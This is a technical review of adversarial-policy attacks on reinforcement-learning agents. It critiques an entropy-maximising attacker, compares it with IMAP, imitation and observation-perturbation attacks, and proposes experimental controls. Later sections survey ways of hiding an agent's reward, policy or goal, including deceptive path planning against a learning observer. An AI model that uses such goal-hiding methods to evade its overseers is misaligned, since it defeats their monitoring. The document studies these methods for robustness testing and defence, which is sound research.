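The landmarks lie in a square with sides of length 2, so no two can be more than 2.83 apart. If the two remaining agents sit on their landmarks and the attacker abandons the third, the group loses at most $3 \times 2.83 = 8.5$ points per step, and about 2.5 on average for randomly placed landmarks. If all three agents were also touching, the group would lose another 6, so the reward could never fall below −17.5.

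A reward of −14 is within that limit, although a missing teammate alone would not usually lower the average over ten runs that far. A reward of several hundred below zero is far outside it and requires even the nearest agent to be dozens of units from every landmark. Both remaining agents must therefore have left as well, so the entropy attacker did disrupt its victims.

#### Confusion or flight

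The same code gives reason to doubt that the victims became erratic. An agent that pushes steadily in one direction reaches a speed of 0.2 units per step, so it can travel 100 units in 500 steps. If all three agents did this, the group's reward would end at about −900, near the bottom of the plot. If all three instead chose at random among their five actions (pushing in one of four directions or doing nothing), a typical agent would be about 4 units from its starting point after 500 steps, and the group's reward would be around −20.

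Negative rewards in the hundreds therefore require victims that keep moving in the same direction, as they would under a low-entropy policy. These figures assume the plot shows the total the code returns. Summing or averaging differently would change them by a factor of three, too little to affect the conclusion. Fujimoto and colleagues report the group's reward but not the victims' entropy during the test, which would show directly whether the attacker had made them uncertain.

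Another possible explanation is that an attacker that leaves the area gives the victims observations far outside the range they saw in training, since each agent observes the positions of the other two relative to its own. In Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the maintained version of the task, an episode lasts 25 steps by default, long enough for an agent to travel at most 5 units. If the original training episodes were about as short, the victims had never encountered a teammate 50 units away, and their training did not determine how they would respond. Gleave's fallen robot also harmed the victim's performance through what the victim observed.

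The attacker had not trained with these victims either. It had learned to raise the policy entropy of an agent in its own training group, and that agent kept learning throughout, unlike the fixed victims in the board games.

#### The missing comparisons

The researchers did not test the group with a third agent that moved at random or did nothing. An agent that moves at random stays within a few units of the landmarks, so testing one would show how much the group loses when one member stops helping. Testing a scripted agent that leaves in a straight line at full speed would show whether distant position readings are enough to drive the others away. If the scripted agent did as much damage as the entropy attacker, training on entropy would have added nothing.

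Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* ran controls of this kind when it repeated Gleave's attack on You Shall Not Pass. Its attacker won 71% of games by falling down and moving seemingly at random. The victim did not fail in this way against an opponent that actually moved at random, or against one that never moved its joints, so the attacker's training clearly mattered in that game.

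### Attackers that saw only actions

The other board-game experiments used the full three-stage method, which ends with the attacker learning from its records without playing. For comparison, the researchers trained some attackers on game results and others on rewards of −1, 0 or 1 assigned to each state at random.

In Breakthrough, the entropy attacker won close to 100% of its games. The attacker trained on game results won 40 ± 20%, and the one trained on random rewards won around 10%. In Havannah, all three did about equally well.

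The Breakthrough attacker reached this level almost at once. The researchers tested it every 500 updates, which is little more than one pass through the recorded transitions. The copy of the network that supplies the learning targets changes only once every 100 updates, so by the first test, information about a reward could have travelled back only about five moves. If the attacker was already winning by then, it was winning with very little planning.

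Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that entropy helped because the exploring attacker won less than 1% of the recorded games. The record contains at most about 10,000 games, so an attacker trained on results had fewer than 100 wins to learn from, whereas entropy gives a score at every state.

Frequent scores are a reasonable explanation for why entropy beat game results here, but they cannot be enough on their own, because random rewards also give a score at every state and produced a win rate of only 10%. The scores must also have favoured positions that were good for the attacker. Entropy would have done this if, as the researchers also suggest, this victim's entropy was high where its value was low. Anyone with the victim's network could check this by computing entropy and value for the recorded positions.

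The researchers attribute the Havannah result to the victim's weakness. They think it had never really learned to win and was mostly guessing, so its actions contained less useful information. This explanation is hard to judge with only one victim per game, because the two victims differ in game as well as strength. Attacking several Havannah victims trained to different levels would separate the effect of strength from that of the game.

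The Havannah result also casts doubt on the earlier runs. The plot covers win rates from 25% to 55%, so attackers trained on random numbers won at least a quarter of their games. In the runs with access to the policy, the attackers trained on results, value and number of moves all won about 40%, and they may have learned nothing useful about Havannah.

### Why the attacker with less information won

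The entropy attacker that could read the Breakthrough victim's policy won almost no games, even though it had exact probabilities and up to 100,000 games to correct its mistakes. The attacker that saw only actions had to work from rough estimates and a fixed record. If raising the victim's entropy wins games, the better-informed attacker should have done at least as well as the other.

Neither of the researchers' explanations accounts for this, because both also apply to the attacker that could read the policy. That attacker received a score at every state, and since it computed entropy directly from the victim's action values, it would have benefited from any inverse relationship between the victim's entropy and value.

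Attackers trained on game results also improved, winning about 40% of games when they learned from records, up from almost none when they learned by playing. Something about the second set of experiments seems to have helped both kinds of attacker. The exploration stage may have produced more varied data than the attackers gathered for themselves in the first set. The test games may also have differed. The researchers describe the random openings when discussing attackers that learned by playing, but do not say whether those that learned from records faced openings of the same length. A shorter opening would have left the attacker in a better position and could have raised every win rate.

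Other differences could explain why training on entropy then worked so much better than training on game results. The entropy attacker had a lower discount factor, which makes learning from records more reliable. It also had a penalty for unseen states, which the researchers do not mention for the attackers trained on game results or random rewards.

The bias in the entropy estimates could also matter, because it favours states that the attacker has seen often. An attacker that learns from counts may therefore follow common lines of play, whereas the attacker that read the policy had no such incentive. The victim's number of legal moves is a less promising explanation for the puzzle, because having more moves raises both the exact softmax entropy and the estimate.

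The victim may also have been easy to beat. It trained only against random players, which rarely advance a single piece across the board, so it may never have learned to stop an opponent that does. An attacker that learned to advance a piece could then win most games, whatever its reward. An easy test is to run a script that always advances the attacker's leading piece when it can. If the script wins nearly every game, the published result is better explained by this victim's training than by entropy.

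### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful controls change only the score the attacker receives for each recorded state, and keep the records, network, discount factor, penalty and test openings the same.

| Score used instead of the victim's entropy | What a win rate near 100% would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same entropy scores, shuffled among states | Which states get high scores does not matter |
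| Logarithm of the number of times the state occurs in the records | The attacker wins by following common lines of play |
| Logarithm of the victim's number of legal moves | Giving the victim many options is enough, whether or not it is uncertain |
| Highest possible entropy minus the victim's entropy | Making the victim predictable works just as well |
| Zero for every recorded state | Avoiding unfamiliar states is enough |

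The published random-reward attacker resembles the shuffled version, but its discount factor and range of scores differed from the entropy attacker's. A properly shuffled version uses exactly the same set of scores as the entropy attacker. The shuffle should stay fixed while an attacker trains, and the tester should repeat the experiment with several shuffles in case one happens to favour good positions.

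Entropy is confounded with visit counts and the number of legal moves, so a stricter shuffle would swap scores only between states that match on both. If the attacker still wins, those two numbers are enough to explain its success. If its win rate collapses, the victim's choices must contain information beyond visit counts and the number of legal moves.

Fujimoto and colleagues published results for exact entropy with learning by playing, and for estimated entropy with learning from records. Finding out why the better-informed attacker lost would require testing the other two combinations, exact entropy with learning from records and estimated entropy with learning by playing. If an attacker with exact entropy also wins nearly every game when it learns from records, the way of learning made the difference. If it still loses, errors in the estimated entropy were somehow helping the other attacker.

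A tester should also record the victim's exact entropy during the test games, because an attacker that wins without raising that entropy has found some other weakness.

These controls all need more than one victim. A reasonable minimum would be several Breakthrough victims with different random seeds and at least one that trained against competent opponents. They also need enough attackers, because win rates varied so much between them. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, reliably detecting a 20-point difference between two kinds of attacker takes about 16 of each. Ten of each would be more than enough to detect the gap between 100% and 10%, but some of these controls may produce smaller differences.

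### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the entropy attack or the results of such controls. The nearest later work concerns the value-minimising attacker. Bairamian and colleagues, at the game company Ubisoft and McGill University, wanted to speed up the training of "exploiters", agents that search for weaknesses in a game-playing agent so that it can learn to fix them. They do not cite the 2021 attack. Their exploiter's reward is

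$$R - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_{\text{vic}}(s', a)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary game reward, $s'$ is the position the victim faces next and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The second part drops out when the game ends.

Another agent's only reward was the negative of its opponent's evaluation of the next position. In tic-tac-toe, where the opponent's evaluation was perfect, this agent did about as well as the one with the mixed reward. In Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, the agent's average score stopped improving at about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. Yet adding 1% of the same faulty evaluation to the game reward made an exploiter learn much faster than the game reward alone.

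These results fit those of the 2021 value-minimising attacker, which did well in Breakthrough but no better than the others in Havannah. Bairamian and colleagues argue that a fixed agent's value function will almost never be accurate against a new opponent, because the agent cannot adapt to how that opponent plays. An attacker that relies only on that value function is misled by its errors. The comparison is loose, since the 2021 attacker added up the victim's value over future positions and the Connect 4 agent looked only one position ahead.

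The mixed reward also worked in the commercial fighting game For Honor. Over 100 hours of training, it produced 16 exploiters that could beat their target in 85% of duels, compared with 13 for the game reward alone. The mixed reward requires both the game reward and the victim's value function, so this result is not evidence that an attack can work without them.

Repeating the Breakthrough experiment should not cost much. The game software, OpenSpiel, is free, and the original experiments ran on machines with two graphics processors.

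## Choosing between this attack and others that lack the victim's reward

A tester who can run only a few attacks has to decide whether to include entropy maximisation. Researchers have since published several other attacks for opponents who do not know the victim's reward. These attacks differ in what they use instead, and some actually need the reward.

Two works from 2026 use the phrase "reward-free" in another sense. SAPA corrupts the data a victim learns from, while Rathbun and colleagues corrupt the simulator it trains in. Neither tests how a trained agent copes with a hostile opponent.

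### Attackers that see whether the victim succeeds

An opponent who does not know the victim's reward function may still be able to tell whether the victim succeeded. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) designed the Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP) for this situation in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*. IMAP observes the state and whether the victim completed its task. It doesn't use the victim's training reward, which may be more complicated and include, for example, penalties for wasteful movement.

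A signal that arrives only at the end of a game gives an attacker little to learn from, so IMAP adds a bonus for exploring. Zheng and colleagues tried four bonuses:

- state coverage, for spreading play evenly over many states;
- policy coverage, for reaching states that earlier versions of the attacker rarely reached;
- risk, for drawing the victim towards a chosen state, by default its starting position;
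- divergence, for acting differently from earlier versions of the attacker.

State coverage also maximises an entropy, but that of the visited states rather than the victim's actions. The attacker can therefore get a high bonus even if the victim's policy has low entropy in every state. IMAP estimates how rare a state is from its distance to other recorded states, so it can handle continuous states that never repeat exactly. An optional rule lowers the bonus's weight when the last update made the attack less successful.

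In You Shall Not Pass, policy coverage with this rule won 83.91% of games, compared with 59.64% for Gleave's attack. The attacker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing. In a penalty shootout, the success rate rose from 47.02% to 56.96%. When the bonus covered only the attacker's own states, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 60%, so the gain seems to come from pushing the victim into new situations.

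These figures are comparable only within one study. Gleave's attack won 86% of games in its original You Shall Not Pass experiments, more than IMAP did here, but only 56% when Bui and colleagues tested it.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked simulated walking robots, this time by altering their observations. Some of these victims had trained with WocaR, a method that prepares an agent for the worst such alterations. The best bonus for each task cut the WocaR-trained victims' performance by 54%, 34% and 38% on three tasks (four tasks, according to the abstract). An earlier attack with no bonus cut it by 49%, 31% and 29% on the same tasks. The bonuses added between 3 and 9 percentage points, and picking the best of the four bonuses after seeing the results makes the improvement look larger.

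No single bonus worked in every task. In one walking task where the victim is rewarded only for success, the attack with the risk bonus cut the victim's score from 0.95 to −0.04, while the attack with no bonus lowered it only to 0.85. In a similar running task, the risk bonus had no effect. The policy coverage bonus did best on average, and Zheng and colleagues recommend trying it first.

A developer always knows whether an agent succeeded, so IMAP is usually a better first test than entropy maximisation. Many outsiders know too, since anyone who plays a board game sees who won. Entropy maximisation suits the narrower case of an attacker who can see what the victim does but not what it is trying to achieve. It may also help when the attacker almost never wins, as in the Breakthrough records, but IMAP's bonuses address the same problem.

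A tester can compare the two directly, because IMAP accepts any bonus that depends on how often each state comes up. The victim's policy entropy qualifies, which gives the objective

$$J = -P(\text{victim succeeds}) + \tau \sum_s d(s)\, H_{\text{vic}}(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of play spent in state $s$ and $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. If this attacker does no better than one with a coverage bonus, the victim's uncertainty has told it nothing useful beyond where to explore.

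#### Scoring failure by rules

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use attackers that take no part in the victim's task but share its surroundings, such as other cars on a road. The attackers' reward comes from rules about how the task can fail. The two main rules measure damage to the victim and delay to its task, and the researchers set the weight of each by hand.

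Bystanders often see too little to apply the rules at every step, so a neural network with a memory of earlier steps estimates each step's score from what they can see. During training, its estimates for a whole game must add up to a final score, which is zero if the victim completed its task and large if it did not. The attackers need to know the outcome and the victims' condition only at the end of each game.

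In four scenarios of the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims' win rates fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. In two driving simulations, they fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at a junction. The junction test had three attackers and one victim, and three extra cars might block a junction even if they had not learned to attack. Repeating the test with three such cars would check for this.

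An attack that targets a list of failures written in advance is a better choice than entropy maximisation when the attacker has only a partial view and the ways to fail are obvious, as in driving. However, entropy maximisation needs no such list, so it might find a failure that nobody expected and that the other attack wouldn't look for.

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several reward functions, the attacker trains briefly on each, and a second language model picks the best from the training statistics, which include success rates. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, the resulting rewards include bonuses for destabilising the victim. The method later tests for critical states by replacing some of the victim's actions with random ones and measuring how far its return drops. A developer can do that easily,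 but an outside opponent cannot override the victim's actions and does not know its return.

### Attackers that copy the victim

An attacker that has watched a victim for long enough can use imitation learning to train a copy that stands in for the victim. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, an early example, the attacker learns a copy from recorded play, then decides at each step whether to alter the victim's input so that the victim takes the worst available action.

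The main attraction of training an attacker against a copy of the victim is that it needs fewer encounters with the real one. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that attacks needing many encounters are unlikely to be a serious threat unless the victim is easy to query. The same objection applies to an entropy attack that counts a million actions. Casper trained attackers first against copies of football-playing agents and then against the real agents. In other experiments, the attacker faced the real victim from the start and received a model of the victim's behaviour as extra input. He describes the findings as preliminary.

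Bui and colleagues developed the second approach. Their copy predicts the victim's next action, and the attacker uses the prediction to choose its move. The copy and the attacker learn together, because the attacker's changing play keeps bringing the victim into new states. In humanoid sumo, the attacker won 72% of matches, compared with 36% for the best earlier attack. In You Shall Not Pass, it won 67%, no better than the earlier attack's 68%. In sumo between four-legged robots, it won only 3%, while an ordinary opponent won 39%, because the attacker had learned to play for draws.

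One experiment tested how much the predictions mattered by setting the part of the attacker's observations that showed the victim to zero. The attacker still won 66% of humanoid sumo matches, while the best earlier attack's win rate fell to 1%. But the copy that made the predictions still received the whole state, so its predictions may have given the attacker some information about the victim's position as well as its intentions.

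Copying the victim does not always help. Zheng and colleagues point out that an earlier attack using a copy won 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, while they measured 59% for Gleave's attack, which does not use a copy.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents AdapAM, an attack on teams of agents. AdapAM first builds a copy of every team member from its observations and actions. At each step it picks one member and a harmful action for it, then uses the copy's internals to find a small change to that member's observation that should produce the action. The team's win rate fell to 0% in four of the six StarCraft and football scenarios. In the other two, which had more agents, it fell to 22% and 28%, and a rival attack that disturbed every member did slightly better there.

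An attacker with a copy of the victim can predict how the victim will act, but it still needs an objective to maximise. Bui's attacker maximises its own reward minus the victim's. AdapAM trains on the negative of the team's reward and, during training, can also control the chosen team member's actions directly. Neither is reward-free, though both could use the outcome of the game or the victim's policy entropy instead.

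A tester can therefore combine copying with entropy maximisation. If the tester has a simulator but can observe the victim only briefly, copying is the better place to start, unless the developer has made the victim hard to copy. The copy can also serve as the fitted model for estimating entropy, but imitation methods such as Bui's include a term for the copy's own entropy, which can make the copy more or less random than the victim.

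### Attackers that alter what the victim perceives

An entropy attacker cannot choose what the victim does. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of an attacker that makes an autonomous car slow down at a particular crossing to cause congestion. The car need not crash or become uncertain, so an entropy attacker would have no reason to seek this behaviour.

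Their attacker starts with demonstrations, recordings of the behaviour it is meant to induce. It makes small changes to the victim's observations, while a second network is trained to distinguish the victim's resulting behaviour from the demonstrations. The attacker receives more reward when the second network confuses the two. It has to see the victim's observations, but one version does not see the victim's actions. Neither the victim's reward nor the outcome of its task is ever used.

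The targeted attack was tested on a simulated robot arm, using victims trained to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted, such as opening a window when the attacker wanted it closed. In seven of ten tasks, the attacked victim earned at least two-thirds of the reward that an agent trained for the attacker's task would earn. In the other three, it earned 13%, 33% and 53%. The paper attributes these weaker results to a bigger difference between the victim's normal behaviour and the target behaviour.

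The version without access to actions did nearly as well. The arm's movements follow predictably from its actions, so a sequence of states gives most of the same information. The attacker used 20 demonstrations per task, but four worked about as well. The attack is less effective when the victim's observations are images, which have many more values to alter.

*RAT* (2024) also steers a victim towards chosen behaviour by altering its observations, but it learns the target behaviour from human preferences instead of demonstrations. Yamabe and colleagues classify it as needing white-box access.

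Andam and colleagues give their attacker no target behaviour at all. They rely on the fact that agents in a team usually receive consistent information about their surroundings. Their Align attack trains a network, $f$, to predict each agent's observation, $o_i$, from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. It then makes small changes to the observations that increase the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\right)^2$$

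where $n$ is the number of agents. In a game where two agents must surround a moving object, for instance, each might see it in a different place and fail to coordinate.

Andam and colleagues report that 1,000 samples are enough for Align, although their main experiments collected 5,000 transitions. Align needs far less data than Fujimoto's attacker because it learns only how the agents' observations relate to one another and does not plan several steps ahead.

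A second version, the Hadamard attack, works without observing anything. It adds a fixed pattern of equal positive and negative changes to each agent's observations, and any two agents' patterns agree in exactly half their positions. Across 22 environments, Align was more consistent than Hadamard. Hadamard matched or beat Align in several tasks where agents had a limited view, but did little or no better than random noise in three StarCraft scenarios.

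These attacks are worth running if an opponent could tamper with the victim's sensors or communications, but otherwise their results can greatly overstate the danger. Yamabe's objective could in principle reward an attacker that makes only legal moves, but the published experiments all alter the victim's observations.

### Inferring the victim's reward

An attacker could also try to infer the victim's reward from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then train on the negative of that reward. The inference is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

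A delivery drone that always follows a river to its depot might be rewarded for reaching the depot, for staying over water, or for both. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with this behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. If the attacker wrongly infers that the drone is rewarded for staying over water, it will try to push the drone over land, where the drone may reach the depot just as quickly.

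The problem remains even if the attacker knows the victim's exact action probabilities. Take a victim that trained with an entropy bonus and follows the best policy for that objective, a softmax with temperature $T$. For this victim, $T \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where both values include future entropy bonuses. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward must be

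$$r(s,a) = T \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The expectation is over next states in the victim's training environment. Watching the victim reveals $\pi$ but not $V$, and every choice of $V$ gives a reward for which $\pi$ is optimal.

The simplest choice is $V = 0$ everywhere, which makes the reward $T \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Its average over the victim's actions is $-T H(s)$, so an attacker that minimises this reward maximises the victim's Shannon entropy. For this kind of victim, the Shannon version of the entropy attack is therefore a form of reward inference with $V$ guessed to be 0.

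That guess can be badly wrong. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.5, setting $V$ to zero gives an inferred reward of −0.35 for every action, whether both actions are worth 0.9 or both are worth −0.9.

During play against the training opponents, the terms in $V$ cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the value of the starting state. They stop cancelling when an attacker changes which states come next. The harm from leading the victim into worse states than it met in training therefore depends on $V$, which the victim's actions do not reveal.

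Reward inference can improve on entropy maximisation only if the attacker has information beyond the victim's behaviour. For example, the attacker might know that the reward arrives only at the end of a game, or be able to watch another agent that learned the same task in a different environment. Watching the same frozen victim for longer makes the estimate of $\pi$ more accurate but still leaves $V$ undetermined.

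Casper's thesis introduces Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation, an algorithm for a related problem. It learns a copy of the victim and estimates the victim's action values from recorded play alone. The football attackers used models of this kind as extra input, so the experiments did not directly test whether opposing an inferred reward works.

### Picking attackers for a test

No published study appears to compare any of these attacks with Fujimoto's on the same victims. ARB4WM compared entropy with other objectives, but only for an attacker that alters images. A tester therefore has to choose mainly based on what a real opponent could see and do.

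If the opponent can tell whether the victim succeeded, IMAP with policy coverage is a sensible first choice, and the tester can try entropy as an alternative bonus. If the opponent can see the victim's actions but not its success, and can make only legal moves, there are few tested alternatives to entropy maximisation. Attacks on perception are worth testing only if the opponent could alter the victim's inputs. To compare attackers fairly, a tester should give each the same number of encounters with the victim and measure the victim's average return.

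| Attack | What the attacker must observe | What it maximises | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | States and the victim's actions | The victim's policy entropy | Nearly 100% wins in Breakthrough from actions alone, but no advantage in Havannah | High entropy may not mean harm |
| IMAP | States and whether the victim succeeds | The victim's failure, plus an exploration bonus | 83.91% success in You Shall Not Pass | The best bonus varies by task |
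| Neutral agents | A partial view, plus the outcome and the victims' condition at the end | A score for failure, set by rules | Victims' win rates fell to between 0% and 28% in six scenarios | Finds only the kinds of failure in its rules |
| Bui's imitation attack | States, the victim's actions and both sides' rewards | Its own reward minus the victim's | 72% wins in humanoid sumo, but 3% in four-legged sumo | Uses the victim's reward |
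| AdapAM | States and the team's observations, actions and reward | The negative of the team's reward | Team's win rate fell to 0% in four of six scenarios | Uses the reward and must alter observations |
| Yamabe's behaviour-targeted attack | The victim's observations and demonstrations of the target behaviour; actions are optional | Similarity to the demonstrations | At least two-thirds of the target reward in seven of ten tasks | Must alter observations; weaker on images |
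| Align | The team's observations | Inconsistency between the agents' observations | Tests in 22 environments | Must alter observations and needs a team |
| Reward inference | States and the victim's actions | The negative of the inferred reward | Preliminary work on estimating action values | Many rewards fit the same behaviour |

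## Hiding a policy from an observer

The entropy attack works from the victim's actions, so one response is to make those actions less informative. Fujimoto and colleagues assume that developers generally do not do this, and that an attacker can therefore extract a policy just by watching it. In their workshop abstract, they called for a better understanding of policy obfuscation. They dropped that call from the full paper, posted in December 2021, and did not include obfuscation among its three proposed defences. They do not explain the change, but obfuscation is an awkward defence here because many ways of hiding a policy make it more random, and this attacker seeks out randomness.

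### Three different secrets

A developer might want to hide an agent's reward function, its policy or its goal. The goal is what the agent is pursuing on a particular occasion, such as which of three depots a drone is flying to.

Keeping the reward secret does not hide the policy, because an observer can estimate the agent's action probabilities by counting its actions. If a drone turns left at a junction 90% of the time, someone who watches it pass 100 times can typically estimate that figure to within about 3 percentage points. Even deleting the reward function after training would not prevent this, since a trained agent doesn't need it to act and would behave the same without it.

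An observer can also know the policy without knowing the reward, as when the observer knows that the drone follows a river but can't infer why from its route. A drone whose policy is public can still hide its goal for part of a trip if its routes to all the depots start the same way.

The entropy attacker needs to know only how evenly the victim spreads its choices in each state. It does not need to distinguish a victim that turns left 90% of the time from one that turns right 90% of the time. A defence could therefore hide which actions the victim prefers and still leave the attacker all the information it uses.

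### How much of the reward leaks

Some researchers have tried to protect the reward by adding noise during training. They usually aim for differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can depend on its secret input. Replacing the reward function with a very similar one can then change the probability that the trained policy falls in any given set by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. This limit is strict at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the factor is about 1.1, but loose at $\epsilon = 10$, where it is about 22,000.

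Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether this protects the reward. They trained agents with eight private algorithms on 24 maps of FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, at eight levels of privacy and with no privacy. They gave an attacker the map and the finished policy, and had it work out a reward function that would make that policy optimal. The distance between the reconstructed reward and the true one did not depend on $\epsilon$, and the strictest setting protected the reward no better than training without noise.

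The noise made no consistent difference to what leaked, although the attacker did not always recover the whole reward. On one map, the reconstruction showed a dead end as rewarding. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the noise. Deep Q-networks leaked the least and value iteration the most, although their policies earned similar returns. The privacy guarantee also covers only nearly identical reward functions, whereas an observer looking for the valuable squares on a map doesn't care about tiny differences.

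An older idea is to make the policy as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above some minimum:

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \geq E_{\min}$$

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, prove that maximising policy entropy subject to a minimum expected reward does not hide the agent's preferences from an observer who knows the policy exactly. The resulting policy is the one that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning would produce for the reward $\lambda r$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that depends on the minimum. Any two rewards that share a maximum-entropy policy rank all policies in the same order, so if the observer finds a reward $\tilde{r}$ that produces the same policy, it gives the agent's true ranking. Giving up more reward doesn't help unless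 the agent gives up so much that it acts completely at random.

For example, the earlier victim, with action values of 0.9 and −0.9, picks the good action 97% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this to 71%, but an observer can still see which action the victim prefers.

In experiments, the observer recovered a reward from ten recorded demonstrations. An agent trained on that reward earned almost as much as the best possible policy, even when the victim had given up much of its own reward.

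The theorem concerns the environment in which the observer watched the victim. The victim's behaviour does not determine its state values (as explained in the section on choosing between attacks), which matter once an attacker changes which states come next. The recovered reward can therefore rank policies correctly in the original environment and still mislead an attacker.

Chirra and colleagues propose misleading the observer instead. Their Max Misinformation algorithm gives the agent an "anti-reward" for behaving unlike the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and maximises it while keeping the true reward above a minimum. In one version, the anti-reward for an action is $-\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, which is largest for actions the optimal policy would rarely take. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.03 in a four-room maze and 0.05 in FrozenLake, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for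 a method that adds noise. On randomly generated environments the two methods were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.31. A second version of the anti-reward protected the reward less well than noise in all three settings.

The agent misleads the observer by where it goes, so it needs little or no randomness. Chirra and colleagues point out that the maximum-entropy policy is more random than theirs but readily reveals where the high rewards are. Their method can hide the reward with a policy that an observer could copy easily.

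*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a sensor that hides its true utility function by altering its responses so that the function only just explains them. The designer sets the degree of hiding with a coefficient between 0 and 1. At 0 the responses don't change, and at 1 the true utility function lies on the edge of the set of utility functions that fit the data. The method makes the smallest change that achieves the chosen degree of hiding, because larger changes reduce performance more.

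### Hiding the goal

Someone trying to guess an agent's goal can ask how wasteful its behaviour would be under each possibility. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, model the observer this way. For each candidate reward function $r_i$, the observer adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{t} \left( Q_i(s_t, a_t) - \max_{a} Q_i(s_t, a) \right)$$

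The total is zero if the behaviour so far is perfect for $r_i$ and negative otherwise. The observer then gives each candidate a probability proportional to $e^{\Delta_i}$ times its prior probability. Suppose a drone could be flying to either of two depots, A or B, which seemed equally likely at the start. If its route has wasted 2 units of value for depot A and none for depot B, the observer is 88% sure that it is going to B.

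Their "ambiguity" agent picks, from the actions that make progress towards its real goal, the one that leaves this observer most uncertain. Their "irrationality" agent mixes good actions with ones that make no sense for any of the candidate goals. On 40 path-planning maps and 10 Pacman maps, both agents' goals were harder to infer than an honest agent's, and the irrationality agent's were the hardest. But at its more irrational setting, that agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as necessary.

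Liu and colleagues also showed parts of the paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its goal. After seeing a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance at identifying the goal, but they generally improved as they saw more. With three possible goals and three-quarters of the path visible, they identified the ambiguity agent's goal more often than the honest agent's, by less than 3 percentage points.

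The ambiguity agent maximises the entropy of the observer's belief about its goal. Its own policy has zero entropy, apart from ties, because its past path determines its next move. An observer could therefore learn to predict each move while the destination stayed secret on every trip. Conversely, if an agent chooses at random between two equally short routes to the same depot, its goal is obvious even though its policy is uncertain.

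These methods have weaknesses even as ways of hiding a goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) found that the ambiguity method failed when agents had to learn without a model of their environment, because the agents explored the wrong states. In the paper's replacement method, the agent follows the deceptive policy during training so that it explores the states it will need. Without a model, this method performed about as well as the original does with one.

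Hiding a destination is harder when the observer learns between trips. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the observer a neural network that guesses the destination from the first part of a path. After each trip, the observer saw the whole path and the true destination and updated its network. Existing methods failed because the observer learned to recognise a fixed deceptive path just as it would an honest one. An agent that adjusted after each trip did better at first but fell further and further behind.

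Their method, DeMP, also adjusts its policy after each trip. Every few trips, it changes the starting policy for those adjustments, using a model of how the observer learns. This kept the agent deceptive for longer in grid worlds without adding much to its path cost. However, the agent received the observer's prediction after every trip, and a real opponent would have no reason to share it.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes leaving an observer uncertain from making it believe something false. Only the first clearly calls for randomness, because an agent can deceive an observer while behaving predictably, for example by always setting off towards the wrong depot.

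An agent can't avoid leaking some information. A drone that must land at its depot will reveal which depot is its own. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) separates what a task forces an agent to reveal from what the agent could avoid revealing. Its method compares what an observer would see in two worlds that differ only in the secret, and trains the agent to make the two views as similar as possible. The training signal has to cover everything the observer sees. If it covers only one channel, an agent that reveals everything through another channel can score the same as one that reveals nothing. For example, a car that encrypts its steering commands still shows onlookers which way it turns.

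### Making the policy itself hard to infer

To hide a policy, a designer first needs a measure of how much each observation gives away. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an observer who watches an agent move between states and estimates the probability of each move. If state $q$ follows state $s$ with probability $p_q$, a single observed move from $s$ gives away

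$$\iota_s = \frac{1}{\sum_q p_q (1 - p_q)}$$

which they call the transition information. It is 2 for an even choice between two next states and 5.6 for a 90–10 choice. For a certain move it is infinite, since the estimate is exact after one observation. One divided by this number is the smallest error variance that an unbiased estimate from a single move can have.

The total given away on a trip also depends on how many moves the observer sees:

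$$I = \sum_s x_s \, \iota_s$$

where $x_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. Karabag and colleagues minimise this total while requiring the agent to reach its target with at least a chosen probability. The two parts pull against each other. An agent that spreads its moves evenly gives away less with each one, but it also wanders, so the observer sees more of them. In their smallest example, one of two actions leads to a second state where the observer is also watching. The best policy takes that action 38% of the time instead of half.

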